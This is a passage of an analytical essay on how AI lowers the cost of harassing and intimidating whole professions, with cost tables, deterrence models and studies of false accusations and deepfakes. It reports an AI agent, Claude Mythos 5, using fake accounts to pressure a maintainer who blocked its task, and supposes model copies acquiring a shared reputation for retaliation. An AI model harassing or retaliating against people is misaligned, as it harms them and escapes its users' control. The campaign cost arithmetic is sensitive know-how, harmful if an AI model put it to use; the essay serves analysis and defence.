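Harassment can take up far more of the victim's time than the attacker's. If an attacker spends one minute checking a complaint written by a model, and the inspector and her employer need ten hours to answer it (both figures are illustrative), they spend 600 times as long on it as the attacker. Sending one complaint about each of 10,000 inspectors would take the attacker 167 hours, a little over a month of full-time work. The inspectors and their employers would spend 100,000 hours, or 57 staff-years, answering them.

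The imbalance is much smaller for anything the victim can ignore. She can block a sender in seconds, and a model can sort her messages and draft replies as cheaply as the attacker's model wrote them. But if someone complains about an inspector to her licensing board, she has to respond, and she can't safely leave that to software. She may also have to read the abusive messages herself, or find someone who will, in case one contains a real threat.

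The defenders in the Mythos 5 episode had a fairly easy task because they could settle the matter by reading the code. An accusation about someone's past takes much longer to check.

### What still costs money

Platform enforcement makes accounts more expensive to maintain by raising the price of each new one and by removing accounts sooner. If each account costs *a* and survives *t* weeks, keeping *k* accounts active against one victim for *D* weeks costs *kDa*/*t*.

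The price *a* depends on what the platform checks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the market for fake-account verification and found in 2025 that passing a text-message check cost on average about $0.26 with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Japan makes phone companies verify their customers' identity, which probably explains part of the difference. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a profile.

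The next table applies these prices to six months of harassment with two accounts active at a time. The totals are illustrative and assume two cents a day for the model, $85 for an identity, and the same €60,000 per staff-year as before.

| Item | Per target | For 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| A person writing for half an hour each working day | €2,200 | €22 million |
| A model writing every day | under $4 | $36,000 |
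| Accounts with an American phone number, replaced weekly | $14 | $135,000 |
| Accounts with a bought identity, replaced monthly | $1,020 | $10 million |
| Accounts with a bought identity, replaced weekly | $4,420 | $44 million |
| One half-day visit to the victim's street | €140 | €1.4 million |

A phone check alone barely slows an attacker down. If platforms also check identity and remove accounts every week, the accounts cost more than the human writer did, which would undo most of the saving from AI. Attackers can cut this cost by using one account against many victims, but an account that writes to fifty inspectors is easier to spot. They can also avoid platforms, since most employers and licensing boards accept complaints by email.

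There is some evidence that such barriers stop agents. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle. In one run, this was a sign-up test meant to keep out bots. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because another model simulated the obstacles, and Mythos 5 did get its accounts on the real GitHub.

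Strict enforcement can also hurt victims. If X restricted Hui Bo because of the reports against him, the operators used the platform's own enforcement against him. A platform that acts quickly on large numbers of reports will remove more fake accounts, but it will also silence more people who were reported by fake accounts. Counting only reports from established accounts would reduce this risk, but the platform would then ignore some genuine victims who have just joined.

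The table's low figure for a visit leaves out travel and the risk of arrest, and 10,000 visits would take 40,000 hours, or about 23 staff-years. A government can send its own police, but a property developer would have to hire people, any of whom might expose the campaign. Visits are therefore the part of a campaign that attackers still have to ration. But a few may be enough, because colleagues who hear about them can no longer be sure that the threats in their own inboxes are empty.

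## Saturation: when it pays to target a whole profession

For about $20, an attacker can now research someone, write a smear about them and send them hostile messages every day for six months from accounts with American phone numbers. That figure doesn't include the cost of checking the facts or reaching a wider audience, or the risk of getting caught. At $20 per target, many attackers could afford to target a whole profession, but this may not achieve more than ruining a few careers.

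### When a profession is saturated

We can treat a profession as saturated when more than half of its members believe that the attacker will target them if they make a decision the attacker dislikes (half is an arbitrary cut-off).

Saturation differs from indiscriminate abuse because its threats depend on what the target does. Software that insults every election clerk in a state, whatever they do, can drive people out of the job without steering the decisions of those who stay.

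An attacker can also threaten every inspector in a country while being able to attack only ten. As long as nearly all of them comply, the inspectors may never discover this limit. If a few hundred refuse in the same week, most will come to no harm and will learn that the threat was largely a bluff. An attacker with the means to saturate the profession could go after everyone who refused.

### Lists of mid-level people

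Nobody seems to have used AI to target a whole profession so far. The closest cases are lists of mid-level people that groups with opposing politics have compiled, some published and some private.

Fortune (2024) reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave the American Accountability Foundation $100,000 in 2024 to publish the names of 100 federal employees, or about $1,000 a name. The group's head, Tom Jones, worked from a home office in Kentucky and relied partly on tips. The first list covered mid-level and senior immigration officials, whom the project's website called "targets", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump ‘Deep-State’ Purge Vow Boosted by Heritage-Funded List* (2024). By August 2025 the group had named 175 federal employees. Most had little or no public profile, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Goddard's *Group Seeks to Purge ‘Subversive’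 Federal Workers* (2025).

The group's DEI Watchlist showed the photographs, salaries and job histories of 93 people who worked on diversity programmes. In October 2026 the Washington Post found that two-thirds of those who had lost or left their government jobs were still out of work, as Gettys (2026) recounts in *Right-wingers gloat that purged Black workers can't find jobs*. One of them, Dia Harris, had applied for more than 560 jobs and was filling grocery orders for $16 an hour. Unsolicited cash-on-delivery pizzas arrived at the homes of several people on the list.

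The list may not be why these people lost their jobs. HotAir's *Washington Post Presents a DEI Sob Story* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the Post's figures that the government fired 32,000 full-time workers and that officials had marked more than 200 people for dismissal after President Trump ordered an end to diversity programmes. Specialists who lose their jobs at the same moment, in a field that employers are leaving, would have trouble finding work even without a list. The best sign that the list had its own effect is a recruiter's remark to Harris. He said his company relied on federal contracts and couldn't hire Harris because officials "probably support the watch list", a reason that didn't depend on the recruiter's own opinion of Harris.

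Canary Mission, an anonymous website, profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews, many of them students and academics. From March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security had analysts go through the site's more than 5,000 names, according to a federal judge's opinion summarised in Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025). The analysts compiled around 200 reports, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the academics who sued. JTA (2025) reports testimony that more than 75 per cent of the deportation referrals from the analysts' unit were based on the site. Immigration agents held Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student the site had profiled, for more than six weeks.

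The pesticide industry had a private equivalent. A St. Louis firm called v-Fluence ran Bonus Eventus, a members-only network for about 1,000 people, including pesticide executives and government officials. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the network held profiles of more than 3,000 organisations and 500 critics of pesticides or genetically modified crops, many with home addresses. It apparently profiled some little-known Indian researchers because they had signed a petition. The US government's aid agency channelled over $400,000 to the firm between about 2013 and 2019 for the network and other services. Even if all of that money had gone on the 500 personal profiles, each would have cost only about $800. The real cost could be higher, because the firm also had private clients.

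The firm says it only collects and shares information. Its profiles could not frighten people who didn't know about them, but they may still have harmed them. Michael Antoniou, a London professor whom the firm profiled, said he doesn't know who read his profile or whether it lost him opportunities (Gillam, Gibbs and Debre, 2025, *Profiling of pesticide industry opponents halted after company practices exposed*).

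On the other side of American politics, the Irish activist Dominick Skinner runs ICE List from the Netherlands. It names people who work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers often wear masks during arrests. Skinner's group used AI to reconstruct masked faces, then searched online for matches. By August 2025 it had named at least 20 masked officers, Ng reports in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* About 60 per cent of the matches were wrong, so volunteers had to check them before publication.

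AI turned out to be a small part of the project. By early 2026 it had around 500 volunteers and listed more than 1,500 people on its site, and Skinner said over 90 per cent of those listed were identifiable from information they had published themselves (The Telegraph India, *Viral European website names US immigration agents, puts ICE secrecy under scrutiny*). Leaks added far more names. In January a whistleblower passed on about 4,500 names, roughly tripling the database (Bedigan, *Personal information of 4,500 ICE and Border Patrol agents is leaked online*). In October a non-profit published hacked records on 41,191 Homeland Security employees and contractors, about 10,000 of them at ICE (Manríquez, 2026, *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online*).

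The department told Bedigan that death threats against law enforcement had risen by 8,000 per cent. The Telegraph India notes that the department has given no evidence for the surge in violence it describes. Skinner says he wants public shaming and accountability. He publishes no home addresses or phone numbers, though he accepts that a name is enough to find them.

Jones's organisation also has "accountability" in its name, so the word doesn't settle whether either list is an intimidation campaign. The grounds for removing someone from a list are more informative. The American Accountability Foundation accepts removal requests from people who can prove that they have resigned or lost their jobs, according to an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. ICE List has deleted entries for people who left the agency. Any list of current staff would drop people who leave, but a group that asks for proof of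 departure has made it clear that it wants people to leave their jobs.

All four lists were cheap partly because their makers left the harm to others. A list-maker with a powerful enough reader has almost no delivery costs. Canary Mission supplied names and the government made the arrests. Jones's group could rely on an administration that was already firing people, v-Fluence could rely on its members, and Skinner could rely on the officers' neighbours.

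### The case for saturation

The argument that attackers will move from a few victims to whole professions has four premises:

1. The cost per target has fallen.
2. Cost was what kept attackers from going after more people.
3. Attackers gain more by adding victims than by hurting the same ones more.
4. Mild attacks still deter.

The fall in cost matters most for attacks that need to reach only a few readers, such as an inspector's employer, her licensing board or recruiters who check lists before hiring. It matters much less when an attacker has to advertise a smear to the inspector's whole town, because advertising then makes up nearly all of the remaining cost.

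Most attackers may never have wanted more victims. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence saw no change in whom governments target, and Carlini and colleagues expect language models to do little for states that already have all the resources they need. But Jones told the Post that the only regret about the DEI Watchlist was not having had "the time or resources" to profile more people. The remark was a boast in an email, but it is consistent with what the group paid per name.

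The labour required seems to have limited even the US government. To work through the names on the Canary Mission site, officials moved analysts from counterterrorism, trade and cybercrime units, according to Courthouse News' *Terrorism units reassigned to target student protesters* (2025). They produced reports on about 4 per cent of the people listed. The law may explain much of that low share, though, since the team was looking for foreigners to deport and the site also lists American citizens. Cost probably held back partisan groups more than governments.

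It is less clear that a richer or better-equipped attacker should add victims. AI makes severe attacks cheaper too, so the attacker could ruin fifty careers instead of twenty and leave everyone else alone. Harsher attacks on the same person eventually stop helping, because an inspector who has resigned has nothing more to concede. The choice depends mainly on how many decisions the attacker needs to influence. A property developer who wants one permit gains nothing by frightening 5,000 inspectors, whereas a movement that wants to stop the certification of an election across a whole state needs many county officials to give way, and those who refuse may be enough to defeat it.

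Few inspectors would pass an unsafe building to avoid a mild attack that causes them $500 worth of trouble. Studies that found certain punishment more effective than severe punishment often involved people who could obey fairly easily, such as those with an overdue court fine. Mild attacks should therefore work where giving way is also easy. A volunteer can decline to help at the next election, a reviewer can turn down a paper, and a software maintainer can let a doubtful change through.

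Skinner is counting on something like this. He says ICE officers fear exclusion, such as no longer being invited to the pub by their friends, more than violence. On the other side of the same conflict, the government is accused of using mild penalties too. *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (Fischler, 2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs allege that DHS used technology to identify people who watched its agents at work and then retaliated against them, in some cases by cancelling their access to faster airport security lanes. That penalty is small, but it may be enough to keep people from watching arrests, because staying at home is a small concession. Mild attacks may lose some of their force, though, once everyone has suffered one.

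### What $100,000 buys

Suppose that an attacker has $100,000 and wants to intimidate a profession of 5,000 people. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Strategy | Cost per target | People attacked | Harm to each | Expected loss per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin a few careers | $5,000 | 20 | $50,000 | $200 |
| Attack everyone mildly | $20 | 5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Attack mildly, with $200 for delivery | $220 | 454 | $500 | about $45 |

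With the budget and the size of the profession fixed, the expected loss depends only on how much harm each dollar does. Ruining a career does $10 of harm per dollar and a mild attack does $25, but adding $200 per target for delivery reduces the mild attack's figure to about $2.30. Saturation does less harm than ruining careers once delivery costs more than $30 per target. Its advantage also disappears if AI cuts the price of ruining a career to $2,000, because the attacker could then ruin 50 people and the expected loss would be $500 either way.

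These averages are calculated as if the attacker picked victims at random. The American crime policy scholar Kleiman, quoted by the Niskanen Center, called harsh punishment of whoever happens to get caught "random draconianism". An intimidator would rather attack people who refuse, which makes each person's risk depend on how many others refuse.

If *R* people refuse and the attacker can ruin 20 of them, each refuser faces an expected loss of 20 × $50,000 / *R*, as long as *R* is at least 20. That is $200 if all 5,000 refuse and $10,000 if only 100 do. If the attacker instead mildly attacks every refuser, each loses $500 however many others refuse.

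Now suppose giving in would cost each person $400, including the guilt. Mild attacks would make all 5,000 give in, and refusing together wouldn't help, because the attacker can afford to hit everyone. The threat of ruined careers would work only if people expected fewer than 2,500 colleagues to refuse, so the profession could defeat it by refusing together.

If giving in would cost $1,000, mild attacks would persuade nobody, no matter how many people they reached. Ruining careers would still work as long as fewer than 1,000 people refused. Saturation is therefore better for extracting small concessions from a united profession, while exemplary targeting is better for extracting large concessions from a divided one.

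### Rare harms that people overestimate

People don't treat a 0.4 per cent chance of disaster as 0.4 per cent. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from people's choices between gambles how much weight they give to a probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

For losses they put *γ* at 0.69, which gives a chance of 20 in 5,000 (0.4 per cent) a weight of about 2.2 per cent, more than five times the true probability. Multiplied by $50,000, that weight gives nearly $1,100, more than twice the certain $500 loss from a mild attack on everyone.

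This overstates the effect, because Tversky and Kahneman also found that people are less sensitive to each further dollar of loss. If the pain of losing *x* dollars grows as *x*^0.88, as they estimated, a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $50,000 is as bad as losing about $640 for certain. Exemplary targeting still comes out slightly ahead. People need only treat the 0.4 per cent chance as 1 per cent for the two strategies to be equal.

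Participants in such experiments were told the odds of each gamble, but nobody tells an inspector her chance of being smeared. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. An inspector who has worked for twenty years without meeting a victim may ignore the danger. She is more likely to overestimate it if she has just read a long article about a victim.

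Sympathetic coverage of a victim can help the attacker by making the threat more widely known. Many federal employees who had never looked at the DEI Watchlist probably learned about it from the Washington Post's account of Harris's job applications and shrinking retirement savings. If the list had named 5,000 people and made each one's job prospects only slightly worse, there would have been less of a story.

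### Files on everyone, attacks on a few

An attacker can also compile files on everyone and save severe attacks for a few. Kleiman worked out why this might work while studying how police and probation officers could punish less and deter more. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains his reasoning using a game with two people, Al and Bob.

Suppose obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished and an expected loss of $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both break it. Now suppose the enforcer announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al obeys, because he would be certain to lose $15 if he didn't. Bob would then be the only one left to punish, so he obeys too,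 and the enforcer punishes nobody. The same reasoning extends to a third person and a fourth if the enforcer announces an order, because nobody wants to be the first rule-breaker on the list.

*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) describes the general result as tipping. If people respond to the threat, making each violation more likely to be punished can reduce the total number of punishments, because it moves the group from mostly disobeying to mostly obeying. For an intimidator with the budget to ruin 20 careers, a priority order would have the same effect as a larger budget. Members of a profession could no longer protect themselves by refusing together, because those at the top of the order would expect to be punished for refusing.

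Each person who refuses on principle uses up one of the attacker's 20 attacks. If the first 20 people in the order all refuse, the other 4,980 are safe, so the attacker would want to put the most stubborn people last. A dossier might help identify them, though past behaviour is a weak guide to who will hold out under threat.

Suppose a file and a personal warning cost $5 per person. The attacker in the earlier example would spend $25,000 on all 5,000 people and have enough left to ruin 15 careers instead of 20, but every member of the profession would know that the attacker had a file on them. Some of the research may already be done. The Daily Beast's *Humiliation for DHS as 1,000+ ICE Staffers Out Themselves Online* found that a recruitment website had used AI to collect many ICE employees' emails and phone numbers, some of them personal, for anyone who signed up.

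Kleiman advised authorities to warn potential offenders and then punish a few quickly and severely, as *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* explains. The same paper cites a study by Blais and Bacher in which a letter reminding policyholders of the penalties for fraud changed their behaviour. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing schemes that warn likely offenders in person, treats the threat as a form of advertising that works partly because it is personal.

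A phone call in the United States shows how frightening a warning can be when the caller seems to have a file on the target. OPB's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) reports that a man called from a blocked number and asked for Carly Williams by name, hours after her spouse had stopped at an immigration incident. He said he was from Homeland Security, asked who else drove her car, and told her that people who did such things were going onto a "domestic terrorist watch list". ICE denies having a database of protesters, and the caller may have been bluffing, but Williams had no way to tell and found the call terrifying.

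The Canary Mission case had some features of this strategy, although no one announced an order. Analysts had written reports on only about 200 people, but more than 5,000 could find their own names on the same site as people the government had investigated.

A private attacker would find this strategy harder than the police do. Each of 5,000 warnings is evidence of the threat, and some recipients will take theirs to the police or a newspaper. The attacker also has to find out who refused. Even for public authorities, the results are mixed. Kleiman pointed to HOPE, a Hawaiian programme that gave people on probation swift, certain and short jail terms for violations, but a later trial in four other American counties found no fall in re-arrests compared with ordinary probation.

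If the strategy works, few people are attacked. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US Justice Department, Kleiman reasoned that very lenient penalties lead to little actual punishment because each penalty is small, and very severe ones do so because few people offend. Similarly, a low number of attacks on a profession can mean either that nobody is threatening it or that nearly everyone has given in.

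### Which attackers would choose saturation

Attackers differ in what they can spend, what they want and what they stand to lose. The budgets in the table are rough and partly illustrative.

| Attacker | Budget | Usual motive | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Millions, often with hundreds of staff | Silencing critics, controlling institutions | Low abroad; courts and elections at home |
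| Firm | Hundreds of thousands to millions | A permit, a contract or protection for a product | High: lawsuits, assets and clients |
| Partisan group | Around $100,000, plus volunteers | Removing opponents from their posts | Low where publishing names is legal |
| Lone person | Up to a few thousand dollars | A grudge | High if identified |
| Misaligned AI agent | The accounts and computing time it has | Getting past an obstacle to its task | None for the agent; its developer can withdraw it |

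States have the broadest aims but have needed AI the least. A government can dismiss people it employs without having to smear them. Lawfare lists the dismissal of 100 US intelligence officers over messages in a group chat and the removal of all six of the FBI's executive assistant directors. Dismissals on that scale already resemble saturation, but only an employer can carry them out. AI matters more to a government that wants to pressure people it doesn't employ, such as exiles or foreign officials.

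A firm can afford saturation but usually has no motive for it, and it has a lot to lose. Gillam and colleagues report that after journalists exposed Bonus Eventus, v-Fluence took down the profiles and cut staff, and several corporate backers cancelled contracts. v-Fluence's founder blamed rising costs from what he called harassment by litigators and activists. If each $20 attack also carries an illustrative expected penalty of $500, a budget of $100,000 covers only 192 of the 5,000 professionals, and the expected loss per member falls to about $19. Most firms would do better to target only the few people who can decide their case.

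Partisan groups have the most to gain from cheaper research. They often want to influence thousands of officials, they lack staff, and publishing true information about public employees is often legal. Ng reports that existing US law allowed Skinner's use of AI to name officers, and Skinner also works beyond the reach of the American authorities. The Heritage grant paid for 100 names at $1,000 each. At $3 per AI profile, it would cover more than 33,000, though without the checking that keeps a list credible. These groups also publish under their own names, so an official who sees a colleague on a list knows who put the name there and why.

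With AI, one person can target as many people as used to require an organisation. At $20 each, $5,000 would pay for attacks on 250 people, or one election official in every county of any American state except Texas. The danger comes from the few people with a grudge against a whole profession. Most people with a grudge have one person or one office in mind, and they can go to prison if the police find them.

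A misaligned AI agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developer and user did not intend, would have no interest in intimidating a whole profession for its own sake. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts against one maintainer because that person was blocking its task. But developers deploy the same model in thousands of places at once, so if its copies tended to retaliate against whoever rejected their work, each incident would add to a reputation for retaliation that all of them shared. A whole profession could then face intimidation without anyone having planned a campaign. No model is known to have behaved this way, and a developer who noticed could withdraw the model everywhere at once, whereas no court can do the same to a partisan group.

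## Whether mass accusations lose their force

As false accusations multiply, each one becomes less convincing, but only if readers know how common they have become. If an attacker smears every inspector in a country, for example, readers who know this may stop believing smears about inspectors. Even then, many of the harms would remain, because they don't depend on anyone believing the accusation.

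### The arithmetic of a cheap accusation

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accused person is guilty. If a share *g* of people are guilty, and accusations reach a share *a* of the guilty and a share *f* of the innocent, then

P(guilty, given an accusation) = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of people who are both guilty and accused, and the denominator is the share who are accused. Take a profession of 10,000 people, of whom 5 per cent have accepted a bribe (all the numbers here are illustrative). Suppose that while accusations take work to produce, half of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent are accused. Once anyone can produce an accusation for a few dollars, suppose those shares rise to 90 per cent of the guilty and 80 per cent of the innocent.

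| | Accusations take work | Accusations are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people accused | 250 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Innocent people accused | 95 of 9,500 | 7,600 of 9,500 |
| Chance that an accused person is guilty | 72% | 6% |
| Chance that an unaccused person is guilty | 2.6% | 2.6% |

In the second case, an accusation is almost no evidence of guilt, because a reader who hadn't heard it would already have put the chance of guilt at 5 per cent.

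Accusations lose much of their value long before everyone has been accused. Suppose the same 5 per cent are guilty in a profession of 5,000, and half of those 250 people face a true accusation when accusations still take work to produce. If attackers also smear 125 innocent members, or 2.6 per cent of the innocent, an accusation is as likely to be false as true. An attacker who relies on a few devastating smears therefore becomes less effective when somebody else sends thousands.

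The last row of the table, however, shows that even when accusations are cheap, an accused inspector is about twice as likely to be corrupt as an unaccused one. If a corrupt employee would cost a recruiter an illustrative €50,000, the difference of three percentage points is worth about €1,500. That is enough for the accused inspector to lose the job to an unaccused candidate who is nearly as good. Her disadvantage disappears only when practically everyone has been accused.

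The argument also applies only to claims that readers can't check. If a smear uses a real court file or remark, that evidence is just as strong however many other people have been smeared. Cheap dossiers also make such material easier to find.

### Whether readers make the adjustment

Readers can discount accusations correctly only if they know how often innocent people face them. Three experiments in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) suggest that readers may not think about this enough, because participants reacted mainly to the signal in front of them and less to the system that had produced it. A reader who did the same would still treat a smear as 72 per cent likely to be true after the correct figure had fallen to 6 per cent.

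People also misjudge evidence when they know how informative it is, but here that mistake is much smaller than the one readers make when they don't realise an accusation is cheap. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. A reader who did this with the cheap accusation in the example would put the chance of guilt at 6.2 per cent instead of 5.6.

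Telling readers that a particular accusation is false should work better than a general awareness that many are. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. In one experiment, 86 per cent of those who saw it without a warning judged him guilty because of it, compared with 47 per cent of those warned that it was a deepfake. Across three experiments, about half of the viewers who accepted that a video was fake relied on it anyway. Warned viewers also rated the official less fit for a public position than did people who watched a version in which noise drowned out the confession. Because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the story.

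Discrediting the accuser as well doesn't solve the problem. For *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made a video in which a fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Giving viewers a deepfake warning and telling them that the witness had fraud convictions only halved the video's effect on judgements of guilt. The researchers suggest that people hold on to an accusation when they have no other explanation for what happened. If so, a victim who can show who paid for a smear may be more convincing than one who can only deny it, but the study did not test this.

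Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues' *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to simulating mass accusations. Participants read mock social media posts in which two-thirds of the candidates were accused of misconduct, and later posts refuted half of these accusations. Candidates whose accusations were refuted still got lower ratings than those who were never accused. The gap shrank by about half within half an hour but was still there two days later. It also appeared among participants who remembered the refutation, so forgetting doesn't explain it.

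Retracting an accusation can undo its effect, however. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, told participants something bad about a man called John, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and then retracted it. In two of three experiments, participants discounted the claim completely. This may be because retracted claims persist when they fit what people already believe about a group, and John did not belong to any particular group. A story about a building inspector taking bribes fits a stereotype, and one about an election clerk rigging the count fits what some voters already suspect. Retractions may therefore work less well for mid-level officials than they did for John.

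### Scandal fatigue

Research on political scandals suggests that the public can get used to accusations. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates* (2023), the political scientist Brian Hamel described a study of about 100 scandals involving members of the US House of Representatives between 1980 and 2010. On average, a scandal reduced a member's vote share by four percentage points, or eight if The New York Times covered it, but scandals after 1994 did not reduce it at all. In the same programme, Mandi Bates Bailey described an experiment in which several scandals hurt a fictional candidate no more than one did. *Scandal-ridden campaigns*, which reports the experiment, attributes this to cognitive load, meaning that people can take in only so much information.

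However, fatigue may not be the main reason politicians survive scandals. Rottinghaus (2026), in *Voters shrug off scandals, paying a price in lost trust*, examines 50 years of scandals and finds that politicians seldom face the consequences they once did. The Fulcrum names partisanship as the main cause, since voters excuse in their own party what they would punish in the other. But Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, found that supporters of a governing party turned against it when the evidence of misconduct was unambiguous. Accusations still end some careers, and George Washington University's *If corruption is supposed to end political careers* (2026) lists three members of Congress who resigned amid scandals.

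An inspector has no party whose voters will excuse her, so she can infer little about her own chances from politicians who survive scandals. Bailey's result could even make mass accusations more attractive to an attacker, because if a second scandal adds little to the damage of the first, the attacker gains more by smearing a new inspector than by smearing the same one again.

### Harms that remain when nobody believes the story

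A licensing board that must investigate every complaint can't dismiss one just because most are false. If a board that can settle 500 complaints a year received one about each of the 8,050 accused people in the example, it would need about 16 years to settle them all, and some innocent people would spend most of that time under investigation. The board could reject complaints that arrive without documents, but it would then also reject true complaints from people who had no way to get documents.

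Threats don't depend on anyone believing a smear. A clerk who receives a photograph of her daughter's school will be frightened whatever her neighbours think of her. If she learns that software sent similar messages to thousands of other clerks, she can reasonably conclude that nobody is likely to turn up at the school, but even a small risk to her child may be too much for her.

Employers may drop an accused person to avoid trouble. Software that screens job applicants could also reject accused people, because it may assess each applicant separately and make no allowance for mass smearing. A program that marks down anyone with an accusation online would mark down 8,050 of the 10,000 people in the example. Its maker could correct the error for all its customers at once, which is easier than persuading thousands of recruiters.

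The illustrative $500 of harm from a mild attack could consist entirely of lost time, worry and missed jobs of this kind. If so, discounting the accusations would do almost nothing to protect the profession.

### What guilty people gain

When readers discount accusations, guilty people benefit too. If readers can't tell a newspaper's investigation from a smear, the fall from 72 to 6 per cent also helps a corrupt inspector whom the paper exposes. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call such a benefit the liar's dividend. According to the Brennan Center's summary of their theory, people who know how realistic fakes have become are more likely to believe someone who calls real evidence fake.

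The largest test so far supports the theory for written reports. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five experiments in which 15,287 Americans read or watched real remarks by former politicians and then, in most cases, an invented response. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of readers opposed a politician who did not respond, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the story fake. In a later experiment, a false denial reduced the share who believed that the politician had made the remark from 44 to about 36 per cent, so most of those who would have believed a true report still did. Calling the story fake did not work measurably better than simply denying it, so the existence of fakes may have added little to the old tactic of denial.

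Schiff and colleagues found that calling a video fake helped in only one of four tests, but they ran those tests in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fakes were rarer. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result with real footage of two American politicians slurring their words. The 182 German participants rated the politicians' leadership at 4.1 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale when the politicians called the video a deepfake, and at about 3 when they apologised. However, an apology admits the offence, so some of this gap probably arose because confessing lowered the ratings. The experiment had no group in which the politicians stayed silent for comparison.

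Audiences can also be hard to persuade that a recording is fake. When the Sudanese politician Ardol tweeted that a recording was AI-generated, most commenters rejected the claim, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026). Many thought AI could not have produced its inside jokes and local jargon, and some pointed to his bad reputation. The commenters had good reason to doubt his denial, but judging a recording by such details would work against an innocent victim if a forger had taken them from a dossier.

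A denial in court can help the accused even if the judges reject it, presumably because prosecutors then have to spend time proving that the evidence is real. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander before the International Criminal Court who says that someone cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order.

Measures that help people discount false accusations can also weaken true ones. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general warning about deepfakes made viewers less sure of guilt even when the video confession was genuine, and they advise against such warnings. Digital signatures that show where a recording came from are more precise, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that once most genuine recordings carry one, unsigned recordings become easier to deny. That would hurt a whistleblower who leaves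 a recording unsigned to stay anonymous.

The loss extends beyond individual cases. In Michigan Public's *What does it mean if political scandals matter less?* (2026), Rottinghaus argues that accountability weakens when scandals have less effect. After Watergate, by contrast, Congress increased its oversight of the executive and made government records easier to obtain.

### Stigma and solidarity among many victims

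If nearly everyone in a profession has been smeared, victims may stop feeling ashamed and start supporting one another. Some evidence supports this. Hamel found that members of Congress raised about 35 per cent more money after a scandal broke, and about 60 per cent more when the press covered it, though only after 1994. Many of the donors lived outside the member's district and were probably defending their party. In 1999, Nyla Branscombe and colleagues found that Black Americans who saw more of their bad treatment as prejudice identified more strongly with other Black Americans, which partly offset the damage to their well-being. But loyalty to a party or an ethnic group is probably much stronger than loyalty among building inspectors.

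Colleagues may also turn away from the accused to protect themselves. Hamel's work on Italy found that party leaders were much more willing than voters to punish politicians involved in scandals, partly because the leaders feared for the rest of the party. Being listed together also did not clearly help the people on the DEI Watchlist. Many of them struggled to find new work, though job cuts across their field may be largely to blame.

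Mass accusations can also make readers distrust the whole profession. In the Bayes example, readers always assume that 5 per cent of inspectors are corrupt. If thousands of bribery stories raise that estimate to 20 per cent, readers will put the chance of corruption at 22 per cent for an accused inspector and 11 per cent for an unaccused one. They will then think an unaccused inspector more likely to be corrupt than they thought an accused one was when they assumed 5 per cent.

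Victims can support each other only if they know about each other. They can easily find this out from a website that attacks 5,000 inspectors, but an inspector may never hear about letters sent to her colleagues' employers. Each employer sees a single accusation and may judge it as if accusations were still rare. A union or professional body that collected these letters and published the number could tell employers how common the accusations were and show the inspectors that they were not alone.

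## Chilling channels that open when everyone is a target

Exemplary targeting frightens colleagues and teaches them to avoid whatever provoked the attack, and a single victim can be enough. Other chilling channels depend on how common attacks are. A student choosing a career and an insurer setting a premium both consider the odds of an attack, and twenty victims in a profession of 5,000 barely change those odds. The table lists seven such channels and the evidence that would show each one is operating.

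| Channel | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Entry | Fewer or weaker applicants than for similar jobs that nobody attacks, at unchanged pay |
| Early exit | People leaving before their term or pension date, even from offices with no victims |
| Employers, insurers and professional bodies | New premiums, exclusions or speech rules for a whole occupation |
| Families and colleagues | Fear among people who have received no threats, rising with the number of victims they know |
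| Records, bylines and pseudonyms | More removal requests, unsigned articles and deleted accounts among people who are in no dispute |
| Lenient routine decisions | Fewer refusals, then more of the failures that refusals should prevent |
| Time lost to defence | Longer backlogs, even among people who say they are not afraid |

### Who applies for a job that comes with threats

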